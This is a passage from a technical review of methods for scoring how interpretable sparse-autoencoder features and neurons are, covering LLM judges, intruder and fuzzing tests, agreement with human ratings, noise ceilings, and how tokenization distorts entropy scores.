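A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 or 5 can still pick the clearer of two features. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons in *DUNE* to test a method that splits a neuron into several subunits whose activations add up to the neuron's own. For each unit, they arranged the nine most strongly activating images in a three-by-three grid. Three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, then compared grids from two methods.

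The prompt defines a coherent unit as one that captures a single concept people can name. Most of its images must share something, such as an object, colour, texture or shape. The model has to describe each grid before it chooses "A" or "B".

Each model sees each pair of grids twice, in opposite orders. If a model always picks the first grid, each method gets one of its two votes. The majority of the three models decides the winner, which reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies. With 12 methods and 50 comparisons for each pair of methods, repeated on three datasets, each model made 19,800 choices.

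These precautions do little to address broad themes. The phrase "most images" permits exceptions, and a shared colour counts as a theme. In a sample comparison, all three judges preferred a grid of assorted dogs to one with sea creatures, cats and a roof. The choice is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the unit behind the dog grid responds to dogs in general or to something more specific.

Judging a unit by its nine top images also leaves out weaker activations. On one image model, a matrix-factorisation method called Semi-NMF came first in the pairwise comparison, with a 78% win rate, but seventh in a test of how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images. A win rate also depends on which methods are compared, so adding a poor one tends to raise the others' rates. Win rates can rank methods, but they don't measure how many of a method's units are interpretable.

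Bağcı and colleagues also tried intruder detection on language models. They had to decide what counts as active because their subunits, unlike SAE features, are rarely at exactly zero. In some versions of the test, they counted a passage as activating only if its peak exceeded 25%, 50% or 75% of the unit's maximum, and the intruder could have any activation up to that cut-off. Anyone who uses the test on ordinary neurons will need a similar rule.

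### Counting the examples that fit

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, asked how many of a feature's examples belong together. The judge looks for the largest group that one concept, attribute or pattern can explain. If $S$ is the set of examples and $S_{\max}$ is that group, the score is

$$\frac{|S_{\max}|}{|S|}$$

This score can separate two cases that average similarity does not distinguish. A feature whose ten images show five parrots and five staplers scores 0.5. A feature whose ten images all show things people take to the beach scores 1, if the judge accepts "things for the beach" as a concept.

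That condition is the method's main weakness. Suppose ten examples consist of six dogs, two cats and two horses. The score is 0.6 if the concept is "dogs" and 1 if it is "animals". The instructions must limit how broad the concept can be, because the formula doesn't. A prompt could require the judge to name the narrowest concept that covers the group, and to reject any concept that would also cover many random examples. Hu and colleagues had people check the language model's judgments, and used only human judgments for image-generating models.

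The study sampled up to ten examples at random from all the inputs that activated a feature, instead of taking the strongest, so a second meaning that appears only in weak activations can be counted. But small samples inflate the score. A feature with only one activating example gets 1, and a feature with two can't score below 0.5, so scores are comparable only between features with the same number of examples. The study also sampled only ten features for each SAE at each place in a model, so its averages describe the SAEs only roughly.

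### When to leave out the explanation

Direct judging is better for comparing SAEs or training methods because a weak explainer can't lower the score. Intruder detection with intruders on similar topics is the strongest of the four methods for this purpose, since each answer is right or wrong and the chance level is known.

Asking a model to judge the examples directly doesn't save much computing, however. Fifty puzzles, each with five 32-token passages, contain 8,000 tokens. The detection test by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues needed 7,680 tokens, including the passages for the explainer. Neither figure includes the instructions.

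An intruder score also doesn't show what the feature responds to, so it doesn't help a researcher who searches for features by label. Judges using the rubric write a one-sentence description, and the image judges describe each grid, but neither method tests those descriptions on new examples. A researcher should test a description with detection or fuzzing before using it as a label.

Running both kinds of test on the same features can help show whether a feature or its explanation is at fault. If a feature scores well with hard intruders but badly in detection, the examples have a recognisable pattern that the explanation probably failed to capture. The next step is then to rewrite the explanation rather than discard the feature.

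## Checking the scores against human ratings

An automated score can replace people only if it ranks features roughly as people would. Paulo and Belrose tested this by solving intruder puzzles themselves, which gave each feature a human score, and calculating the Pearson correlation between the human scores and four automated ones. The 2025 version of their study covers 56 features and the 2026 version covers 105.

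| Automated score | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.82) |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.68 to 0.84) |
| Detection | 0.50 (0.27 to 0.67) | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.62) |
| Example embeddings | 0.48 (0.25 to 0.66) | 0.78 (0.69 to 0.85) |

The ranges are 95% intervals, which allow for chance in the choice of features. To calculate one for a correlation $r$ and $n$ features, convert $r$ to $z$, add and subtract a margin, and convert both ends back:

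$$z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}, \qquad r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

For 0.84 and 56 features, $z$ is 1.22 and the margin is 0.27. The ends, 0.95 and 1.49, convert back to 0.74 and 0.90.

Two scores can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap. All four scores cover the same features and are compared with the same human results, so some of the chance variation cancels out. A test for correlations that share a variable gives a p-value of about 0.008 for the 2025 gap between intruder detection and fuzzing. For the top three scores of 2026, even the widest gap (0.78 against 0.75) has a p-value of about 0.45, so the data don't show which is best. Detection is clearly worse than fuzzing, with a p-value below 0.001.

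The language model's correlation with the human scores probably fell from 0.84 to 0.75 because the judge model changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation was 0.84 in 2025 and 0.83 in 2026, while Llama 3.1 70B's was 0.77 and then 0.76, so the 0.75 looks like a result from Llama 3.1 70B or a similar model. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52 in 2026.

The embedding score improved because Paulo and Belrose trained an encoder for the task. They took about 300 features from a different language model that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, and made 100 sets of marked passages for each. The training made the embeddings of passages that activate the same feature more similar to one another than to those of other passages. Without this training, the correlation was 0.42.

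These results suggest that a score needs access to the active token to agree well with human ratings. The human puzzles mark the active tokens, and so do the prompts for intruder detection and fuzzing. Detection, which shows no marks, and the off-the-shelf encoder, which probably can't interpret them, both had correlations of 0.50 or less. The trained encoder could learn what the marks mean, and it caught up with the language models. Using a written explanation seems to matter less, since fuzzing uses one and still does well.

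### Weaknesses of the intruder comparison

All the features with human scores come from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Larger models may have more abstract features, and people and automated judges could agree less on those. For two other models, Paulo and Belrose compared the automated scores only with one another. The trained encoder's scores correlated with a language model's intruder scores at 0.84 on 50 features from Gemma 2 9B, but at 0.67 on 230 features from Pythia-160M. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), so agreement on one model may not hold for another.

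The raters were the authors, who designed the puzzles and know SAE features well, so they may have noticed patterns that other readers would miss. Unlike the language model, they could also remember a feature from an earlier puzzle, though they shuffled the puzzles to limit this.

On a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five puzzles each, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Two people solving separately drawn sets of four puzzles should reach only about 0.5, given how much features differed in the main comparison. The raters probably solved the same puzzles, so if a feature's set was easy, both scores went up. If so, the 0.87 is good evidence that the raters think alike, but not that four puzzles are enough to measure a feature.

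In the main comparison, the human scores came from 10 to 20 puzzles per feature. If a person can solve 64% of a feature's puzzles in the long run, their result on 15 of them has a standard error of 12 percentage points. This sampling error limits how well even a perfect automated score could correlate with the human scores. The limit, called the noise ceiling, is probably about 0.90 here, by a calculation explained at the end of this section, so Claude's correlation of 0.83 is close to the best possible.

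Claude also had the advantage of doing the same task as the people. Both could spot an intruder by its topic or by its scattered marks without understanding the feature. The high correlation is therefore strong evidence that Claude can replace a person at these puzzles, but weaker evidence that the puzzles measure monosemanticity. Fuzzing is a different task from the one people did, so its correlation of 0.77 is in some ways more impressive.

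Two sets of scores can correlate highly without matching. People mostly did better on the puzzles than Claude, so a cut-off chosen from human scores would reject too many features if a researcher applied it to Claude's.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

There is more evidence for image models. Zimmermann and colleagues compared their Machine Interpretability Score with human results for 767 units, each with about 30 answers. The correlation for individual units was 0.80. They estimated a noise ceiling of 0.82 by simulating 30 right-or-wrong answers per unit. Because the score is already so close to that ceiling, these data could hardly show that another score is better.

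The researchers then used the score to predict how accurately people would do the two-image task on units without human ratings. In each of two image models, they picked the 42 unrated units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The average score was 0.99 for the high group and about 0.6 for the low group. When 236 people did the task, they were most accurate on the high group, least accurate on the low group, and in between on the random units from the earlier study. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with old data because the researchers fixed their predictions in advance. The correlation on the new data was 0.85, but it isn't comparable with the earlier 0.80 because choosing extreme units raises a correlation.

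The result depends heavily on how the program measures similarity. The correlation of 0.80 came from using DreamSim, while two older measures, DISTS and LPIPS, gave 0.70 and 0.50. When Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the scores over whole models, all three measures correlated with the human averages at 0.98 or 0.99. A high correlation between model averages is therefore poor evidence that a score works for individual units.

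In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had already tested whether LPIPS could predict people's individual choices. Their program compared each new image with nine strongly activating ones and chose the image with the closest match. It predicted people's choices with an AUROC of up to 0.71 in the early layers of the image model ResNet-50, but did worse in later layers. LPIPS mainly captures local visual structure, so it may work better for early units that respond to colours and textures than for later units that respond to whole objects.

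The human results are also flawed. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-image task but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking. Those images reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so people should have been right about 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, another image model. Apparently, they could rule out the new image that resembled the least activating references without knowing what the unit responds to.

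This shortcut can change which model looks more interpretable. In the original study, people were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured against the new baselines, their accuracy is 23 points higher for ResNet-50 and about 26 points higher for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. The same shortcut can raise the Machine Interpretability Score, so some of its agreement with people may have little to do with understanding the units.

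### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of 16 images, each containing the images that most strongly activate one SAE feature or neuron, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs from a pool of 71 people and took the majority answer. The majority chose the set whose feature or neuron had the higher MonoSemanticity score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. An appendix table gives slightly different figures, ranging from 56% to 100% and averaging 81% over all pairs.

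The 79% agreement overstates how well the score would do on random pairs, because the researchers included about as many pairs with large score differences as with small ones. In one of the SAEs they used, the scores average 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 60% of random pairs differ by less than 0.2. Applying the appendix's agreement rates to random pairs gives an overall agreement of about 68%. The score is good at separating very coherent features from incoherent ones, but only a little better than guessing when two features have similar scores.

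The question also nearly described what the score calculates, so the study tested whether an encoder's measure of image similarity matches people's judgments, which is only part of monosemanticity. Because people saw only the top 16 images, they couldn't notice a second meaning among weaker activations. The choice of encoder made little difference here, since scores based on CLIP also agreed with people on 81% of the pairs.

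### Why embeddings did better on images than on text

In the early results, embeddings looked much more reliable for images than for text, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.48. This is partly because a text feature may respond to a single token, which barely affects the passage's embedding.

The quality of the encoder seems to matter at least as much. With LPIPS, the image score's correlation with human ratings was 0.50, about the same as for text with an off-the-shelf encoder. DreamSim, which is tuned to human judgments, raised the image correlation to 0.80. Training the text encoder on marked passages raised the text correlation to 0.78. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the people did different tasks and the image task used only extreme activations. Still, little evidence remains that embeddings are unsuitable for text when the encoder is trained for this purpose.

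The text encoder was trained only on features that had already scored well on fuzzing and detection. Its scores correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.87) than with human scores (0.78). It may therefore do worse on features whose examples people recognise as alike but language models cannot describe. Researchers who want to use it should include such features when they check its scores against human ratings.

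### Checks on explanations

The intruder study compared explanation-based scores with people's results on a different task. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people do the same task as the language models. For each of 30 features, three annotators read the activating examples, wrote a description and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automated scores averaged only 0.74.

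Both figures can be right because nearly all the scores were high. An annotator and GPT-5-mini disagreed on only about 12 of 450 predictions, but one disagreement can change a feature's score by 0.067. The average automated score was about 0.92 for the kinds of SAE in the study, so a change of that size can easily alter a feature's rank. The match rate is more relevant for estimating an SAE's average score, and the correlation is more relevant for choosing between features.

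The three annotators' correlations were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. With 30 features, the 95% interval for 0.74 runs from 0.52 to 0.87, so these differences could be due to chance. The annotators had a high-school level of English, which may have made subtle patterns harder for them to find. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE. Agreement between two related models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may make the same mistakes.

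The two researchers who rated 40 features for *From Input to Output* also judged how plausibly each interpretation connects what activates a feature with what the feature promotes. They saw neither the automated scores nor each other's ratings. The automated score agreed with each researcher nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Its Spearman correlation was 0.81 with one researcher's ratings and 0.78 with the other's, compared with 0.87 between the two researchers.

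The sample was chosen to include low, medium and high automated scores, which probably raised these correlations. The researchers were also judging written interpretations rather than whether each feature has a single meaning. They agreed less on a more specific question, whether the relation between a feature's inputs and outputs was equivalent, shifted or broken. They chose the same label for 70% of the features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58.

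People's confidence is a poor standard for checking such scores. In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues studied SAE features from six image models and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. Some participants clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new image. Others described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Features from DINOv2 received the highest average confidence, 3.68, but people located them least accurately, and different people's descriptions of them agreed least. Rubrics that give points for a human rater's confidence, like the one Bricken and colleagues used, may therefore give high scores to features that only seem clear.

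Existing concept labels are another human standard and are free to reuse. Colin and colleagues describe an older method, Network Dissection, which compares where each unit is active in an image with regions that people have labelled as particular concepts. A close match is good evidence that the unit represents that concept, but a poor match is much weaker evidence that the unit is uninterpretable, because its concept may be missing from the labels. Colin and colleagues warn that matching a labelled concept is not the same as being easy to interpret.

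### Entropy scores lack a direct check

No published study seems to compare entropy scores with human ratings of the same features. The closest evidence is the 2023 two-image study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which the sparseness of a unit's activations did not predict its human interpretability score. Sparseness depends on how few inputs activate a unit, not on how varied those inputs are, so the result applies only loosely to entropy.

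A future check should plot the human ratings against entropy as well as compute their correlation. Suppose features with an entropy of 1 bit respond to single words, those at 4 bits to unrelated fragments, and those at 7 bits to broad concepts. People might find the first and last groups easy to understand and the middle group hard. The correlation could then be zero even though entropy predicts the ratings well, but a plot would show the pattern. Until someone runs such a check, there is no human evidence that low-entropy features are easier to understand.

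### How to run a check

Researchers first have to choose a task for the human raters. If the raters do the same task as the automated judge, the study tests whether the judge can replace them at that task. The raters should also do a different task if the study is meant to test whether the score measures interpretability more broadly. For example, if the score comes from intruder detection, the raters could also predict which token in a new passage activates the feature.

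The raters should not have designed the score, and they should not know the automated results or whether an item is a neuron or an SAE feature. Colin and colleagues used practice trials and attention checks, and kept about 377 of some 440 participants. Most raters should get separately drawn examples for each feature, so that one easy set doesn't raise everybody's score. Researchers can use a smaller set of shared examples to measure how often raters disagree when they see the same ones.

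The study also needs a control condition with uninformative examples, like the middle-ranked images in the two-image task. If people still do better than chance, their accuracy in that condition is the proper baseline. Researchers may have to measure this baseline separately for each model, as the results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 show.

The choice of features can change the correlation a great deal. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings on a random sample of features. If the same linear relation holds throughout, the correlation would be 0.76 in a sample with twice the spread of automated scores and 0.28 in one with half the spread. A researcher who wants to know how the score will perform on a whole SAE should therefore use a random sample. Extra features with very high and very low scores can help find failures, but the researcher should analyze them separately.

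Using more features makes the correlation estimate more precise. For a correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.85 with 30 features, 0.58 to 0.79 with 100, and 0.65 to 0.75 with 400. Studies with 30 to 50 features can therefore show that a score has some value, but usually not which of two good scores is better.

The noise ceiling depends on how many answers each feature gets. If each feature has $k$ right-or-wrong answers, and the human scores have mean $m$ and variance $V$, chance contributes a variance of about

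$$N = \frac{m(1-m)-V}{k-1}$$

and the ceiling is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{N}{V}}$$

In the intruder study, the mean score was 0.64. The reported share of high and low scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.25, so $V$ is 0.0625. With 15 puzzles per feature, $N$ is 0.012 and the ceiling is 0.90. Dividing Claude's correlation of 0.83 by the ceiling gives 0.92, which estimates the correlation if the human scores contained no chance variation. Simulating answers from the recorded scores, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, tends to put the ceiling too high because those scores already contain chance variation.

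With a fixed number of puzzles, testing more features means collecting fewer answers per feature. The table shows three ways to divide 1,500 puzzles, assuming that features differ as much as they did in the intruder study and that the correlation without noise would be 0.90. The last column is the approximate 95% margin after dividing by the ceiling.

| Features | Puzzles per feature | Noise ceiling | Expected correlation | Margin |
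|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 0.97 | 0.87 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.81 | ±0.08 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.69 | ±0.08 |

The second and third designs are about equally precise, but the third needs a much larger correction, and any error in the estimated ceiling would matter more. About 100 features with 15 puzzles each is a sensible default. If each puzzle takes 30 seconds, the study takes 12.5 hours of work and costs about $200 at the $16 an hour that Colin and colleagues paid.

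When the aim is to estimate a model's average interpretability rather than to check a score, it is better to test more features and collect fewer answers on each. In a pilot with 80 features and 10 trials per feature, Colin and colleagues found that adding features stabilized the average more than repeating trials did. In the main experiment, they spread 1,677 clicking trials per model over 500 to 1,300 features.

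## How tokenization changes the scores

Most language models treat the space before a word as part of the word's token and have separate tokens for capitalised forms. A model can therefore have four tokens for the same word: "cat", " cat" with a leading space, "Cat" and " Cat". An entropy score counts these as four different things.

Suppose a feature for cats is equally active on all four tokens. Its entropy is 2 bits. A polysemantic feature is equally active on " cat" and " tax", so its entropy is 1 bit. Anyone who takes low entropy as a sign of monosemanticity would choose the wrong feature. Removing leading spaces and converting capitals to lower case reverses the order:

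| Feature | Active on | Raw entropy | Entropy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | "cat", " cat", "Cat", " Cat" | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Cats and taxes | " cat", " tax" | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Real features promote many variants of the same word. Liu and Deng list the ten tokens that one Gemma-2-9B feature promotes most. Six are spellings of "point" that differ only in capitals and leading spaces, and the other four are "punkt", "located", "location" and "situated". If all ten had equal weight, the entropy would be 3.3 bits. Counting the six spellings as one token reduces it to 1.8 bits.

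Variants also affect the other token-based scores. Liu and Deng's Levenshtein similarity counts a changed capital or a missing space as an edit, so the cat feature averages only 0.65, and the feature for cats and taxes averages 0.50. Merging the variants changes these scores to 1 and 0.33. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* measures token concentration as the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. A feature that responds equally to 15 words, each with four spellings, is active on 60 tokens and scores 0.5. The study requires a score above 0.5 for high token dependency, so this feature just misses the cut-off, but it would score 1 if the program merged the spellings.

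### Word fragments, rare words and other languages

Tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, usually give common words a single token and split rarer ones. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which is one token in some vocabularies and "dog" plus "s" in others. Many tokenizers also split text at spaces before they build a vocabulary, so they can't make "New York" a single token, however common it is.

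Splitting words into tokens can make a feature look narrower than it is. Suppose a tokenizer splits "butter", "chapter" and "barrister" so that each ends in the token "ter", and a feature is active on that token in all three words. Its entropy over tokens is 0 bits, although the words have no meaning in common. Counting whole words instead gives 1.6 bits.

Splitting can also make a feature look broader. If a tokenizer splits "axolotl" into "ax", "ol" and "otl", a feature equally active on all three pieces has an entropy of 1.6 bits. A feature for an animal with a common name could score 0. Tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces, so entropy is biased against features for rare things. The same applies to languages that were scarce in the text used to build the vocabulary, and to languages like Turkish, which forms long words by adding endings.

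*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* gives an idea of how common fragments are. It takes the 20 tokens that activate a feature most, ignores capitals and leading spaces, and calculates lexical purity, the share of those tokens that belong to the most frequent word. In GPT-2 small, 4,227 features had a purity of at least 0.6 and a top activation well above the next one. Only 364 remained when the study also required the top token to begin with a space. Many of the other 91% probably respond to fragments, but the true share is lower than 91% because the rule also excludes whole words that don't follow a space, such as the first word of a quotation.

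### Comparing models with different vocabularies

The size of the vocabulary limits the entropy. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models that read text one byte at a time, with a vocabulary of 256, to models with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The maximum entropy is 8 bits for the byte models and 15.6 bits for the token models.

Dividing by the maximum doesn't make the scores comparable, because tokenizers split text into different kinds of unit. Suppose a feature for farm animals is active on the last token of "cat", "dog", "horse", "cow", "pig" and "goat". If each name is one token, the entropy is 2.6 bits, or 17% of the maximum for 49,152 tokens. In a byte model, the last tokens are the letters t, g, e, w, g and t, so the entropy is 1.9 bits, or 24% of its maximum. The feature responds to the same six words in both cases, but its raw score is lower in the byte model and its normalised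 score is higher. A feature that is active on every final "t" would score 0 in the byte model.

A difference between two models' average scores can come from their tokenizers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found that single-token features were 46 times as common in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper, the gap can't be attributed to the SAEs alone because the models also differ in tokenizer and training data.

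*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that features in medium-sized SAEs tended to represent several tokens, while those in larger SAEs tended to represent specific ones. A larger SAE may therefore have a lower average entropy because more of its features detect individual tokens, rather than because its features have clearer meanings.

### One token with several meanings

Merging spellings doesn't help when one token has several meanings. A feature that is active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, even if it is active in text about both loans and rivers. Heap and colleagues found that even networks with random weights can produce single-token features, so a score of 0 isn't evidence that a feature represents a meaning.

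*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test of whether SAEs separate the senses of a word. It contains 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half it has different meanings, as when one sentence is about astronauts walking in outer space. The test includes only words that are a single token in GPT-2 small.

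For each sentence, the program finds the SAE feature that is most active on the word. The SAE is right if the top feature is the same for two uses of the word with the same meaning, or different for two uses with different meanings. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows the results for three publicly available SAEs.

| Model | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meanings | Accuracy |
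|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 |

In GPT-2 small, the top feature stayed the same in most pairs even when the meaning changed. In the other two models, it was almost unrelated to the meaning. Part of the gap between models may come from how the words were chosen, since another tokenizer could split a word that is a single token in GPT-2. The SAEs also came from different layers.

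Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 as they increased the number of features from 8 to 64 times the size of the model's activation vector, then levelled off. They also compared three rules for deciding which features are active. ReLU, the simplest, sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations. ReLU had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.76. JumpReLU reached at most 0.67 and TopK at most 0.66.

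Only the first place in that ranking is very informative. An SAE with the same top feature for every sentence would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.67. One JumpReLU SAE had a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50, so its top feature was the same in nearly every pair, whatever the words meant.

The share of different-meaning pairs with different top features, which the paper calls specificity, is just as misleading by itself. An SAE that picked its top feature at random would score almost 100%, because two random choices from 24,576 features rarely match. Specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onward, which is plausible, since each layer can add information from the context. It was also high for an SAE trained on the output of the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. But that SAE had a lower F1 score, so its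 top features may have varied more between sentences regardless of meaning.

PS-Eval is also limited because the most active feature may represent something other than the word's meaning, such as grammar, while a weaker feature separates the senses. In addition, the test counts a feature for the word "bank" as a failure, although "the word 'bank'" describes it perfectly. Whether that feature is monosemantic depends on whether a concept is a word or a meaning, and a researcher has to decide which of these the score should measure.

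### Effects on embeddings, fuzzing and intruder tests

Embedding scores have almost the opposite weakness to entropy because, as Paulo and Belrose point out, the activating token barely affects them. The difference between "cat" and " Cat" therefore hardly changes the score, but a "bank" feature scores badly because the embeddings of passages about loans and rivers are far apart. Low entropy with low similarity can indicate a word with several senses, but the "however" feature described earlier has the same combination, so someone has to read the passages to distinguish the two cases.

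Fuzzing and intruder tests show the scorer which tokens are active, and these may be fragments of words. According to Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Neuronpedia's fuzzing program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. If a feature's activations on the pieces of "axolotl" are 2, 4 and 10, and 10 is the highest in the passage, the program marks "ol" and "otl" but not "ax". The scorer then has to judge whether "olotl" fits the explanation "salamanders". A capable model may work out what the marks mean, but a weaker one may reject a good explanation.

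In an intruder test, if the feature is active only on whole words, a judge could identify the intruder when its random marks split a word. Extending every mark to the whole word, in both the intruder and the activating passages, would prevent this.

Passage length depends on the tokenizer too. In the training text that Altıntaş and colleagues used, 100 billion tokens correspond to about 100 gigabytes with a byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma-2's. A 32-token passage, the usual length in intruder and detection tests, would average about 150 bytes with Gemma-2's tokenizer but only 32 bytes, or five or six English words, with the byte-level one. The judge would see much less context with the byte-level tokenizer and might give a lower score for that reason alone. Passages with a fixed number of words or characters would make the comparison fairer.

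Converting tokens to text and back can also damage the passages. Chen joined stored snippets as text and had Neuronpedia's server retokenize them, and 359 of the 392 resulting passages contained garbled characters. In many tokenizers, one character can be split across several tokens, none of which is valid text by itself. Programs should keep the original text and each token's position in it.

### Leaving out the first token

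Many language models were trained with a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of each text. Every score depends on the feature activations, and leaving out this token can ruin them. Chen recomputed the activations of GPT-2 small features on passages from Neuronpedia and compared them with the stored values. The median correlation was 0.978 with the token and 0.082 without it.

The cause was the first position. Without the special token, the first ordinary token moved into that position, and its activation vector was 29 times as long as the median for the other tokens. A median of 84% of the SAE's total activation fell on that token. Ignoring the first position raised the correlation to 0.985, so omitting the special token barely affected the rest of each passage.

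An error like this could make a single-token feature look as if it responds to almost everything. Suppose a feature responds only to "parrot", but 84% of its recorded activation falls on whatever tokens come first. If those first tokens have an entropy of 9 bits, the feature's score rises from 0 to about 8.2 bits. Explanations would also get worse, because the explainer would receive text with the wrong tokens marked as active.

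Chen's passages were short, mostly 17 tokens, so the first token would make up a smaller share of longer passages. Other models may also be less sensitive than GPT-2 small. Still, the check is easy. Researchers should find out whether the SAE's training data included the special token, prepare their own text the same way, and compare a few features with published activations before scoring the rest. Chen notes that delphi leaves out the special token, so its users should check this too.

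### Merging variants and scoring whole words

The simplest remedy is to remove leading spaces and convert tokens to lower case before adding up the activation. This takes almost no computation, but it can merge tokens with different meanings, such as "US" and "us" or "Polish" and "polish". If a tokenizer splits "concatenate" into "con", "cat" and "enate", the middle piece also merges with the word "cat".

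Scoring whole words avoids the last problem and puts split words back together:

1. Record where each token begins and ends in the original text.
2. Group the tokens into words, using spaces and punctuation. Languages without spaces between words, such as Chinese, need a separate program for this.
3. Give each word the highest activation of any of its tokens. Adding the activations instead would give extra weight to words with many pieces.
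4. Convert the words to lower case, add up the activation for each, and calculate the entropy.

Scoring by word instead of by token makes scores for different models easier to compare, because the same text contains the same words whichever tokenizer the model uses. Some researchers also merge words with a common stem, as *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* does in one version of its purity score. Stemming correctly merges "cat" and "cats", but some stemming programs also merge "universe" and "university". Stemming would not merge "point" with "punkt", its equivalent in several languages.

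It is best to report the entropy before and after merging spellings or scoring whole words. Merging spellings can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged, and a large fall means that much of the apparent variety was only in spelling. Scoring whole words can also raise the entropy, as with "ter", which goes from 0 to 1.6 bits. A large rise suggests that the feature responds to a fragment found in many different words.

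Some features make sense only over stretches of text longer than a token. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for backtracking, or abandoning one plan for another. Such a feature should respond to "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", even though the sentence lacks the word "wait", and should not respond to "Please wait by the entrance". A feature that tracks the word "wait" would get a good token-based score but would get both sentences wrong.

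Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the average activation over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and tested each feature on ten passages that strongly activated it, all from different documents. A feature passed as "high-level" if at least six passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. The pass rate was 34.8% for the SAE that reconstructs chunk averages and 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE, a gap too large to be due to chance with 1,000 features each.

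A comma detector fails this test however easy it is to understand, and averaging over a chunk favours topics over single words, so the result doesn't mean that twice as many features were interpretable. But researchers could apply the same test to features from any SAE. Requiring that no surface rule explains the examples would exclude the "bank" and "ter" features, both of which get a perfect entropy score.

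*Tokenized SAEs* adds a lookup table to the SAE, with an entry for each token. The table can supply the part of an activation that depends only on the current token, so the features can represent other things. This may reduce the number of single-token features, but it doesn't correct the scores of those that remain.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have scored SAE features on models that differ only in their tokenizers, so the size of the distortion in practice is unknown, though the arithmetic shows it can reverse a ranking.

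Related studies measure outcomes other than feature scores. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) evaluated 54 tokenizers by how well models predicted text and answered questions, and found almost no correlation between the two (Spearman −0.02). This evidence is weak because average accuracy was barely above chance in three of the four languages tested, but it suggests that a tokenizer's effect on feature scores would need to be measured directly.

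The models for such an experiment already exist. Altıntaş and colleagues released 14 language models with about a billion parameters each, excluding token embeddings. The models have the same architecture, starting values and sources of training text, but different tokenizers, with vocabularies from 259 to more than 256,000 tokens. A researcher could train the same kind of SAE on each model, run them all on the same text, and compare raw entropy, whole-word entropy and fuzzing scores.

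Comparing raw with whole-word entropy within one model would show how much the tokenizer distorts the measurement. If whole-word scores still differed between models, that would suggest the models had learned different features. However, each model trained on the same number of tokens, so the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer saw 4.7 times as much text as the byte-level one. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text, which could help separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of extra training data.

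## Coherent features from random networks, and other false positives

Researchers usually score a model's features to find out what the model has learned. To draw conclusions from the scores, they need a null baseline, which is a random or untrained version of the same model. If the baseline's features score just as well, a high score is not evidence of learning.

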